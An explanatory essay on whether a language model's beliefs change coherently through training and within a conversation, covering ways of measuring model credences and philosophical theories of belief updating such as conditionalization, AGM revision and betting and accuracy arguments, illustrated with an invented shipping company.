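# Do a language model's beliefs change coherently over time? Training updates and learning within a conversation

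## What does it mean for a language model's beliefs to fit together over time?

Large language models are the computer programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers routinely describe these models as believing things, or as being more or less confident of them. Philosophers have long asked whether a person's beliefs at one moment agree with each other, and whether the person's later beliefs relate reasonably to the earlier ones. The second question is awkward to ask about a language model because its beliefs can change in two very different ways, through training updates and through learning within a conversation.

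Suppose an invented company, Norvane Shipping, has just replaced its chief executive, Anna Reyes, with Tomas Lind. A user pastes the announcement into a conversation with a model and asks who runs Norvane. The model answers "Lind" because the announcement is in the conversation, but the model itself has not permanently changed. If the developer instead trains the model further on a few hundred articles about the appointment, the training changes the model itself. It then answers "Lind" to anyone who asks, even without the announcement in the conversation.

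One correct answer is little evidence that a model's beliefs fit together, because several other answers should change along with it: who will sign Norvane's next annual report, whether Reyes still runs a shipping company, and whom a supplier should write to. Others should stay the same, such as who ran Norvane last year and where its head office is. A few should perhaps shift a little. If Lind has a record of selling off subsidiaries, a sale of Norvane's ferry business is now somewhat more likely. It is not obvious that the same answers should change in both cases, though it may seem so at first. The model can weigh a pasted announcement against what it already believes, since the text could be mistaken or forged. Further training doesn't give the model a claim to weigh in this way, but changes the model itself, including how it weighs claims.

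Synchronic coherence is the fit among beliefs held at one time, and diachronic coherence is the fit between beliefs held at different times. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to language models. A model has a synchronic problem if it believes both that Lind is Norvane's only chief executive and that Reyes is. A diachronic problem can be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.8 that Norvane will sell its ferries, given that Lind takes over. It then learns only that Lind has taken over, and its credence in the sale becomes 0.3. Its beliefs may be coherent both before and after the news, so the fault, if it is one, is in the change between them. Conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for learning, requires the new credence to be 0.8.

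### The parts of a model that can change

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token in the sequence into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. To write an answer, a program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the program might pick "David", and on the next run "Fincher".

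A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it processes text, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and they differ for every text. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in passages from an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training with a narrower purpose. For chatbots, it usually includes a stage in which people rate the model's answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after the developer releases the model.

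What varies in use is the context, meaning all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes a simple chatbot as two loops around a model. The inner loop draws tokens one at a time until it has a reply, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. The model gets the transcript so far each time, and the transcript is all that it has of the conversation. It follows, as the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out, that every new conversation begins with the model in the same state and with no memory of earlier prompts. The user who pasted in the Norvane announcement on Monday and opens a fresh conversation on Tuesday will get "Reyes" again. (Products that remember their users often do so by saving notes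 and inserting them into later contexts, which leaves the weights alone.)

The philosopher David Chalmers applies an older distinction between standing beliefs and active judgements to neural networks. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, but they actively judge it to be so only at some moments. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that a network's weights would encode its standing beliefs and its activations its active judgements. On this view, fine-tuning on the Norvane articles changes a standing belief, while the pasted announcement changes only what the model actively represents, and only until the conversation ends.

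### Reading a model's beliefs

For questions of coherence, a model's belief is a state that represents a claim as true and helps determine what the model outputs. A model doesn't have to be conscious to have beliefs in this sense. To find these states, researchers mostly ask the model how confident it is, look at the probabilities it gives to possible answers, or train a much smaller program to read its activations.

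The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Keeling and Street argue that any single report is sampled, so the model could have given a different figure. Asking a hundred times helps. If 95% is the most common reply and nearly all the others fall between 93% and 97%, the reports are at least consistent with one another. But the wording of the question also matters. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. If the formats measured one stable quantity, their results should have been strongly correlated. The team had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, but found 0.13, 0.25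 and −0.07. Under the scoring in the third format, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds. Of 15,000 numerical reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model passed in more than a quarter of those cases.

Stronger models respond much more consistently when asked about the same case in different ways. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different prompts to a range of models about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used the responses to infer a single number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and checked how well it predicted responses they had held back. In the best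 models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other responses. In weak models it had a good deal less. Comparisons of a weak model's stated confidence before and after some event therefore need identical wording, because the effect of a different prompt could be mistaken for a change in belief.

The second method skips the model's self-report and uses its output probabilities. These attach to tokens, while beliefs concern whole claims, so some bridge is necessary. Hofweber and colleagues build one from the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. Their first thought is to equate the model's credence in p with the probability of "yes" as the next token. That figure is too low, since a model can also agree with "yeah" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting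 and call the total as(p). This is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that do neither, such as a statement that the model cannot discuss the matter. They therefore add up the ways of dissenting as well, ds(p), and take the ratio:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model is asked whether Lind runs Norvane, and it gives a total probability of 0.6 to replies that assent, 0.2 to replies that dissent and 0.2 to evasions. Its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If further training made the model more evasive, and the totals for assent and dissent fell to 0.3 and 0.1, its credence would still be 0.75. This makes the measure useful for comparisons over time, since a model can become more evasive without becoming less confident. Hofweber and colleagues think that counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice.

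The definition excludes replies like "I am quite sure that p" because they describe the model's own confidence, and we want to be able to check that description against the credence. The definition also does not require a model's credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. A model could score 0.75 for "Lind runs Norvane" and 0.4 for "Lind does not run Norvane" and still have credences, though incoherent ones. However, a model with a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern, and the formula alone is not enough to distinguish that tendency from incoherent credences.

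The formula has other limits. It captures what the authors call revealed belief, and it gives the wrong result for a model that can lie by answering against what it believes. The credences it gives also depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only replies that count, a credence of 0.75 at temperature 1 becomes 0.9 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.63 at temperature 2, though the weights and the question are the same. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. Even then, they say, it is at best unclear how to get from probabilities of tokens to confidence in propositions.

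The small program in the third method is called a probe. Researchers run many true and false sentences through the model, record the activations and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. A probe does not depend on the model answering honestly, but it may detect something other than truth. In earlier work the two philosophers re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, so the probes had not been detecting truth in general.

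The three methods capture partly different information about a model's beliefs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions and the option of not answering. Output probabilities and stated confidence both helped predict when a model would abstain, and each added information that the other lacked. Activations recorded just before the answer held more information than either. A shift in one measurement is therefore evidence of a change in belief, and the evidence is stronger when another measurement shifts with it.

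### When does an internal state count as a belief?

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones shows that a model's activations carry information about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what more is needed for the underlying state to count as a belief, and propose four criteria that a state can meet to varying degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs |
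| Coherence | It respects logic and probability, survives rephrasing and extends to combinations of sentences |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output |

The argument for requiring accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well; if they don't, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. But we can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties correlate with truth, such as acceptance by the scientific community. We can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer's credences in the two add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak a requirement, because credences that track what most Westerners believe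 can be just as coherent as credences that track what is true.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because a representation that worked for numbers but failed for cities would be of little help in finding out what a model believes about anything new. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

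A researcher can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing the output. Kumaran and colleagues recently did this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They isolated the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference while the model worked on new questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often. The model clearly uses this state, though confidence in its own answer is narrower than belief in general.

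### Two routes of change

All four criteria concern a model at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss change over time briefly near the end of their article, under the heading "Diachronic Stability". They observe that we expect a person's beliefs to stay largely the same from day to day, and to change in a fairly predictable and reasonable way when the person learns something. Their main example of such change is conditionalization. Their coherence criterion does not require any of this of language models. They consider it a fascinating question which diachronic criteria to add, if any, but think it deserves its own paper and make only a few remarks.

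They give two reasons for holding back. Philosophers accept synchronic constraints on belief much more widely than diachronic ones, so it is not obvious that attributing beliefs to a model is useful only if the beliefs hang together over time. The other reason is the state of the tools. When they wrote, nobody had made a sophisticated attempt to use probes to compare a model's beliefs at different times, and they preferred to wait for the engineering before refining the theory. (The difficulty is considerable, since a probe fitted to one set of weights may fail on another.)

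They then distinguish two ways a model's beliefs can change. During training, an algorithm updates the weights. During what they call an inference cycle, the model works through a prompt or a continuing conversation and takes in new information from the text, but its weights don't change.

They are reluctant to set requirements for training because they find it "far from clear" what stability would even be desirable while the weights are changing. A model's weights are mostly frozen, or nearly so, when users deal with it. They think an advanced model should be fairly stable after some fine-tuning or tweaking, but they hesitate to deny that a model has beliefs because those beliefs don't match before and after a change of weights.

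This is a sensible point about attributing beliefs, but a model may have beliefs both before and after a training run, and the change between them may still be a poor one. The developer of the Norvane model would certainly think so if the model now named Lind as chief executive but still told suppliers to write to Reyes. Developers, unlike most users, deal with the weights from both before and after training.

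Herrmann and Levinstein are more favourable to constraints within an inference cycle. A standard model cannot store in its weights what it learns from a prompt, but it does learn in context and may temporarily revise its beliefs. They say it may be reasonable to insist on some diachronic coherence in this setting. For example, citing the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, they say some beliefs should be stable, meaning that new information does not generally dislodge them. They also suggest that the other criteria could be applied over time, for instance by asking how a model's accuracy changes over a conversation or whether it updates in the same manner across different subjects.

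More recent work suggests that such a constraint would have to cover the model's own reasoning as well as new information from the user. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. The model's credence had changed within the conversation even though nobody had told it anything new.

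Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether and how to extend their criteria to changes in belief over time, because they find both the philosophy and the evidence less clear there than for beliefs at a single time. They expect the question to become more pressing as researchers develop models with lasting memory or with weights that keep changing during use.

### If models have no beliefs

Some philosophers question whether we should attribute beliefs to language models. Shanahan thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. In his view, the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that find things out by engaging with the world. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. The word becomes more fitting as engineers add cameras, tools and bodies. His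 point is about how we use the word, and he doesn't object to saying loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" something. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and say that statements attributing credences to models may turn out to be generally false.

Even if the sceptics are right, much of the question remains. The Norvane model gives one set of answers before the update and another after it, and people who rely on those answers need to know whether the two sets agree. Chalmers offers terms for discussing this without assuming that the model has a mind. He writes of generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind and include even a thermostat's representation that the room is at 60 degrees. In a later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he uses the term "quasi-belief": a system has a quasi-belief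 if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really is one. One can ask whether quasi-beliefs are coherent over time, just as one can with beliefs. Smolin and Wilder make a similar allowance for their own results, which a sceptic could accept in full while denying that they are evidence of belief.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence is a norm for a model only if its internal states aim at truth. If they don't, a model with badly matched beliefs is no more irrational than a faulty thermostat. A sceptic who denies that the states aim at truth can still call the Norvane model unreliable by the standards of the people who use it.

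The outputs of capable language models seem regular enough to interpret as beliefs. A more thorough sceptic might say that they are too erratic for this, which would leave no beliefs to follow over time, but that is an empirical claim that can be checked. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the single inferred number ranked the strongest models' held-back responses with a score of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weaker models scored much lower, so the objection is stronger for them.

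## Must a rational thinker's later beliefs follow from earlier ones?

Before Norvane Shipping appoints its new chief executive, Ruth, who owns shares in the company, gives Tomas Lind an even chance of getting the job. She also wonders whether Norvane will sell its ferries, which she thinks likely under Lind and unlikely under anyone else. Let E stand for Lind's appointment and H for the sale. Ruth's credence in E is 0.5. Her credence in H given E, meaning her confidence in a sale on the supposition that Lind gets the job, is 0.8. Her credence in H given not-E is 0.3. Her overall credence in a sale has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks E and not-E are:

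P(H) = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.55

Norvane then appoints Lind. If Ruth conditionalizes, her new credence in a sale is the credence she already had in a sale given his appointment. With P₀ for her old credences and P₁ for her new ones, and with E as the whole of what she learns, the rule is:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

So she should raise her probability that Norvane sells to 0.8. Before the news, she gave 0.4 to Lind getting the job and Norvane selling, and 0.1 to Lind getting it and Norvane not selling. The remaining 0.5 went to possibilities in which Lind doesn't get the job, which she now rules out. She doubles the other two probabilities so that they add up to 1, which keeps their four-to-one ratio.

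Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, have long regarded this as the right way to learn. If Ruth instead settles on 0.6 for a sale and 0.4 against, she breaks the rule, but her new degrees of belief still obey the laws of probability. Philosophers disagree about whether she has made a mistake.

### Uncertain evidence and predictable changes of mind

Conditionalization assumes that Ruth becomes certain of E. Suppose instead that she hears a rumour about Lind, which raises her credence in his appointment only to 0.9. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The new credence in H is again an average of the old conditional credences, but the weights are the new credences in E and not-E:

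P₁(H) = P₀(H | E) × P₁(E) + P₀(H | not-E) × P₁(not-E)

For Ruth this gives (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1), or 0.75. If the rumour had made her certain, the second term would be zero and Jeffrey's rule would give the same answer as conditionalization.

Both rules leave the conditional credences unchanged, and sometimes that seems wrong. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden describes a problem that Jonathan Weisberg raised. A person sees a jellybean that looks red, becomes confident that it is red, and then learns that she is colour-blind. Her confidence should drop. But before she looked, she considered her eyesight irrelevant to the jellybean's colour, and under either rule, looking cannot make it relevant. Hedden also points out that Jeffrey's rule can fit any change of credence if one treats every complete way the world might be as a separate piece of evidence. The rule therefore constrains Ruth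 only if there is an independent account of what she learned from the rumour.

Before the appointment, Ruth might plan to react weakly to news about Lind, moving to 0.6 if he gets the job and to 0.3 if he doesn't. The average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, is (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45. Her present credence in a sale is 0.55, so she expects to become less confident on average, though nothing has yet made a sale less likely.

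Her plan violates the martingale property, which holds when the expected later credence equals the present one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale; a gambler's winnings in a fair game are an example. If she planned to conditionalize, her expected later credence would be (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.55, which is her present credence. She would still know that her credence would change by 0.25, but not whether it would rise or fall.

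The martingale property is a weaker requirement than conditionalization, so a plan for updating can have the property and still be poor. For example, a plan to move to 0.6 if Lind gets the job and to 0.5 if he doesn't also averages 0.55, but someone with Ruth's conditional credences who followed it would badly underreact to the news in both cases. A violation is still good evidence that something is wrong with a plan.

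Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from 1984, goes further. It requires that one's present credence in H, on the supposition that one will later have credence n in H, be n:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

Anyone who satisfies reflection also has the martingale property, which follows from averaging over the possible values of n. But someone can have the martingale property without satisfying reflection. Under either of Ruth's weak plans, she will have a credence of 0.6 in a sale only if Lind gets the job. Her present credence in a sale, supposing Lind gets the job, is 0.8, while reflection requires it to be 0.6.

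Reflection is clearly partly right. If a patient knows that the test results in a sealed envelope will make her optimistic about her health, she should be optimistic now, even without knowing exactly what they are. But Hedden gives two convincing counterexamples. A man who is going out drinking may expect to believe tonight that he can drive home safely, but he shouldn't believe it now. A woman eating cereal may expect that in ten years she will have no idea what she had for breakfast today, but that gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating cereal. The usual repair is to exempt cases in which a person expects to be irrational or to have lost evidence.

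With that repair, reflection looks like a special case of trusting people who know more. Hedden notes that we should defer to a weather forecaster in the same way. If Ruth is certain that a banker has all her evidence and more, and assesses it rationally, her credence in a sale should equal the credence she expects the banker to have. Her later self usually, but not always, has the same advantage over her.

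### Changing full beliefs

People also believe things without attaching a number to them. The standard theory of how such beliefs should change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Almeida and Casals (2026) explain its three operations in *From Doyle to AGM*. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, contraction withdraws a belief, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. Deciding what to remove can be difficult. In their example, a person believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, and then learns that it is in Brazil. She can't consistently keep all of these beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which one she should drop.

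The AGM rules narrow the choice. Under them, a thinker's beliefs form a set that contains everything that follows logically from its members. After a revision, the set must include the new claim, and it must be consistent unless the claim contradicts itself. If the claim is compatible with her old beliefs, the thinker adds it, draws the consequences and gives up nothing. If it isn't, she first withdraws her belief in its negation and then adds it. Which other beliefs she gives up depends on how firmly she holds each one, which the theory calls its entrenchment. For example, someone who has seen both birth certificates will probably give up the belief that John and Pedro are compatriots.

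Contraction has no counterpart in conditionalization. Once a credence reaches 1, conditionalizing can't lower it, whereas an AGM thinker can withdraw any belief that isn't a truth of logic. One of the original rules for contraction, recovery, is contested. It requires that if a thinker withdraws a belief and then adds it back, she regains every other belief she lost by withdrawing it.

Hannes Leitgeb has tried to connect full beliefs with credences through the idea of stability. On his account, a person should fully believe something only if her credence in it is high, meaning at least above one half, and would stay high if she learned anything compatible with it. Before the appointment, Ruth's credence of 0.55 in a sale is not stable in this sense, because learning that someone else got the job, which is compatible with a sale, would cut it to 0.3. But she can believe that Norvane will sell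 if and only if Lind gets the job. Her credence in that is 0.75 (0.4 for both things happening and 0.35 for neither), and the most damaging news compatible with it would leave it at about 0.58. When Lind gets the job, she adds this to her beliefs and infers that Norvane will sell, and her credence in a sale rises to 0.8. Leitgeb proved that, for beliefs of this kind, AGM revision and conditionalization can always agree in this way.

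A drawback of the agreement is that what Ruth may believe depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she starts to distinguish two other candidates for the job and splits the 0.35 equally between them. Her credence in "a sale if and only if Lind" would now fall to about 0.41 if she learned something admittedly odd, that either the first rival gets the job and there is no sale, or the "if and only if" claim is false. She would therefore have to give up the belief without having learned anything. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, considers a simpler connection, on which a person should plan to believe exactly those things that have a high enough conditional credence. With a threshold of 0.75, Ruth would plan to believe in a sale if Lind gets the job, and to suspend judgement if he doesn't.

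### A bet that Ruth is sure to lose

David Lewis devised the best-known argument for conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The argument treats a credence as a fair price for a bet. If Ruth has a credence of 0.6 in a sale, she is willing to buy or sell, for 0.6, a bet that pays 1 if Norvane sells. Her credence in a sale given that Lind gets the job is 0.8, so 0.8 is her fair price for a version of the bet that the bookmaker cancels and refunds if Lind doesn't get the job.

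Suppose a bookmaker knows that Ruth plans to be only 0.6 confident if she learns that Lind got the job. Before the announcement, he sells her the conditional bet for 0.8. He also sells her, for 0.1, a bet that pays 0.2 if Lind gets the job, which she considers fair because she gives Lind an even chance. If Lind gets the job, the bookmaker offers to buy back the conditional bet for 0.6, which she then also considers fair.

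| | Lind gets the job | Someone else gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a sale | pays 0.8, sells back for 0.6: −0.2 | refund: 0 |
| Bet on Lind | pays 0.1, receives 0.2: +0.1 | pays 0.1: −0.1 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Ruth loses 0.1 either way. Whether Norvane sells its ferries doesn't matter, because she no longer has a bet on it by the time anyone finds out. If she had planned to move to 0.8, she would have sold the bet back for what she paid, and the bookmaker would have had no sure profit. If she had planned to move to 0.9, he would have bought the conditional bet from her for 0.8, sold it back for 0.9 if Lind got the job, and halved the bet on Lind, and she would have lost 0.05 either way. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) explain in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* that a bookmaker can construct such a set of bets against anyone whose credences break the laws of probability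 or whose plan for updating them departs from conditionalization.

The bookmaker has to know in advance which way Ruth will depart from the rule, or he can't tell which side of the conditional bet to take. If she has no plan and happens to settle on 0.6 when the news comes, he can't reliably exploit her. So the argument is mainly about plans, which is also how Zendejas Medina reads it. It also relies on the assumption that Ruth becomes certain of Lind's appointment only if he really has the job. Michael Rescorla objected to this assumption and improved the betting argument to remove it, and Pettigrew (2020) has since extended the repair to an argument from accuracy.

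A more basic objection is that losing money is a practical misfortune, and it isn't clear why it should reveal a fault in Ruth's beliefs. Arguments from accuracy are meant to avoid this objection, since they depend only on how close her credences are to the truth.

### Arguments from accuracy

The most familiar measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score. It gives each credence a penalty equal to the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if the claim is false. A credence of 0.6 that Norvane will sell gets a penalty of 0.16 if it sells and 0.36 if it doesn't.

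In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used measures of this kind to compare plans for updating. They asked which plan a person should expect to be most accurate, given her credences before the evidence arrives. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.8 chance of a sale if Lind gets the job. The plan to move to 0.6 then has an expected penalty of (0.8 × 0.16) + (0.2 × 0.36), or 0.20. For the plan to move to 0.8, it is (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64), or 0.16. Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalizing always has the best expected accuracy. The proof holds for any strictly proper measure, meaning one by which a person with coherent credences always expects them to be more accurate than any alternative.

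Pettigrew and Briggs raise two doubts about this argument. It uses Ruth's current credences to choose between plans, and one can fairly ask why those credences should decide. It also assumes that she should maximize expected accuracy, which some decision theorists reject because they think a reasonable person may be averse to risk. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore look for an argument that needs neither assumption. They score a person's present credences and her plan as a package, by adding the inaccuracy before the evidence to the inaccuracy after it. They prove that if the plan doesn't conditionalize on the present credences, some package that does conditionalize is more accurate however things turn out.

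We can see this in Ruth's case by scoring just three numbers: her current credence that Lind will get the job (0.5), her current credence that he will get it and Norvane will sell (0.4), and the credence in a sale that she plans to adopt if he gets it (0.6). A rival has credences of 0.535 and 0.35 in the first two and plans to conditionalize, which means moving to 0.35 / 0.535, or about 0.654, if Lind gets the job.

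| What happens | Ruth's penalty | Rival's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lind gets the job and Norvane sells | 0.770 | 0.758 |
| Lind gets the job and Norvane doesn't sell | 0.770 | 0.767 |
| Someone else gets the job | 0.410 | 0.409 |

(If someone else gets the job, both move to 0.3, so the table leaves out that part of the penalty.) The differences are small, but the rival does better in every row. The theorem needs a correction for evidence to which a person gives zero credence. Conditionalization doesn't limit how she plans to respond to such evidence, so even a conditionalizing package can be needlessly inaccurate. This doesn't affect Ruth, who gives Lind an even chance.

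The rival does not move to 0.8. Ruth's package is worse because her present credences and her plan do not match, and she could fix this by changing either. Philosophers would say that the requirement has wide scope. A narrow-scope requirement would be that, given her present credences, she plan to move to 0.8. Meacham (2015) notes in *Understanding Conditionalization* that the usual statements of conditionalization leave the scope open, and ends up with two versions of the rule that he considers equally viable.

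### Planning to conditionalize and actually doing it

Greaves and Wallace's argument supports planning to conditionalize. Showing that Ruth must actually move to 0.8 when the news comes requires another premise. One candidate is that people should carry out their plans unless something happens that they hadn't allowed for. Another is that she should still judge by her old credences after the appointment. Pettigrew and Briggs doubt the second, since her old credences don't take account of the news and are defective for that reason.

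They claim somewhat more for their own argument. They say that if it is better to be accurate over a lifetime, a person's earlier and later credences ought to match, as well as her credences and her plans. They admit that a sceptic can reply that only accuracy at a time matters, and they are unsure how to settle that dispute. Even if they are right, the requirement has wide scope. They compare a man who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes his mind, and sells them to a friend at a small loss in the afternoon. He would have done better to do neither, but it doesn't follow that he was irrational to sell. In the same way, if Ruth started with a conditional credence of 0.8 and has since changed her mind, their argument does not require her to move to 0.8.

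It may even be a mistake to think of conditionalization as a plan. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that we judge plans by the results of carrying them out, and that conditionalization does badly when judged this way. Suppose you learn that a friend is buying a salamander, which will be either red or spotted. She likes you to be right, so she will buy whichever one you believe she'll buy, and toss a coin if you have no view. A credence of 0.5 in each seems reasonable. But a plan to become certain that it is red would guarantee that you were right, so it is the better plan by that standard. Horowitz concludes that conditionalizing is a bad plan but a good disposition, since we don't judge dispositions in the same way. Having that disposition would still be a fact about Ruth at one time, before she learns anything new.

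Accuracy arguments don't justify every rule that Bayesians use, either. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) derive the central Bayesian norms from the aim of minimizing inaccuracy, but find that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with that aim.

### One person at two times, or two people

The betting argument counts a sure loss as a sign of irrationality even though Ruth makes the bets at different times. In 1991 David Christensen argued that this proves too much. Easwaran and Stern quote his example in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. A husband's credence in rain is 25% and his wife's is 50%. The husband bets $3 against a bookmaker's $1 that it will stay dry, and the wife bets $2 against the bookmaker's $2 that it will rain. Each thinks the bet is fair. If it rains, the bookmaker collects $3 and pays out $2, and if it stays dry, he collects $2 and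 pays out $1. The couple lose $1 either way, but it isn't irrational for a husband and wife to disagree about rain.

Ruth's loss has the same structure. If she kept her credence at 0.8 and her husband's credence after Lind's appointment was 0.6, the bookmaker could sell her the conditional bet and buy a similar one from him, and their joint account would lose the same 0.1. Anyone who thinks the loss shows irrationality when one person makes both bets needs a further reason to treat the two cases differently.

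Easwaran and Stern think coherence matters for any group of people, or of stages in one person's life, that share a goal and can coordinate to achieve it. The stages of one life usually meet this condition, and a couple managing their savings might too, though strangers usually don't. But a person may sometimes be as free to differ from her past self as from a colleague. So Easwaran and Stern accept that people often have reason to conditionalize, but deny that they always must. This seems to explain why the bets are worrying better than an appeal to personal identity alone does, though it makes the force of the argument depend on circumstances.

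Even if rationality doesn't generally require later beliefs to follow from earlier ones, ignoring old beliefs would be foolish. Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, explains this through memory. He believes that India has more people than the United States, but he can't remember how he learned it. People forget most of their evidence and keep the conclusions, so discarding their old beliefs would mean losing most of what they have learned. But an old belief deserves respect only if it reflects something the person learned. If he decides on a whim that his unborn child is a girl, believing it gives him no reason to go on believing it.

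Christensen tests a possible defense of continuity, that we should keep our old beliefs unless we have reason to think them defective. He imagines meeting an ichthyologist at a party while carrying a device that finds a claim about fish on which they disagree and replaces his belief with hers. He has no reason to suspect any particular belief of his about fish, yet he thinks it would be reasonable to use the device, and just as reasonable if the other person were only slightly better informed than he is. If continuity had a value of its own, a slight advantage in knowledge would not always be enough to outweigh it.

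### Rationality one moment at a time

Hedden goes further and denies that there are any basic requirements of rationality across time. He holds that what a person should believe now depends only on her present state of mind, and that her past and future beliefs have no more authority over her than anyone else's. He contrasts Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours, with the physicists at a conference in Frankfurt, who hold just as many conflicting views among them. Only Frank seems irrational, and Hedden thinks this is because Frank changes his mind when his evidence hasn't changed, while the physicists at the conference have different evidence from one another.

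His main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine destroys a woman in New York and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But when the Los Angeles duplicate gets new evidence, it would be strange if she had to settle that debate before working out what to believe. Conditionalization seems to require her to settle it, because it ties her new credences to the old ones only if the old ones were hers.

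Hedden proposes replacing it with a rule he calls synchronic conditionalization. He assumes that there is a single reasonable set of credences to have before any evidence, and says that a person's credences at any time should equal these, conditional on all the evidence she then has. If she never loses evidence, this gives the same result as ordinary conditionalization. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.8 in a sale once Lind has the job, then Ruth is wrong to settle on 0.6, and she would be just as wrong if she had never thought about Norvane before. Hedden compares the betting argument to a prisoner's dilemma between Ruth's earlier and later selves, in which each does what makes sense by her own credences but together they lose.

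The weak point is the assumption that the evidence always supports exactly one response. Many philosophers think that reasonable people can disagree on the same evidence. If 0.6 and 0.8 are both permissible, Hedden's rule no longer explains what would be wrong with switching between them every hour. He mentions a fallback, which is to require that at each moment a person not be disposed to abandon her credences arbitrarily. But he concedes that dispositions don't always show themselves, so this might still permit dramatic swings. (He also suggests that if several sets of starting credences are reasonable, one should adopt the whole range of them instead of picking one.)

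Hedden's view handles memory loss better than conditionalization does. Suppose Ruth learns of Lind's appointment, raises her credence in a sale to 0.8, and some years later has forgotten who got the job. She has learned nothing new about a sale, so conditionalization leaves her at 0.8 even though she no longer knows why. If the rest of her evidence is unchanged, Hedden's rule returns her to 0.55.

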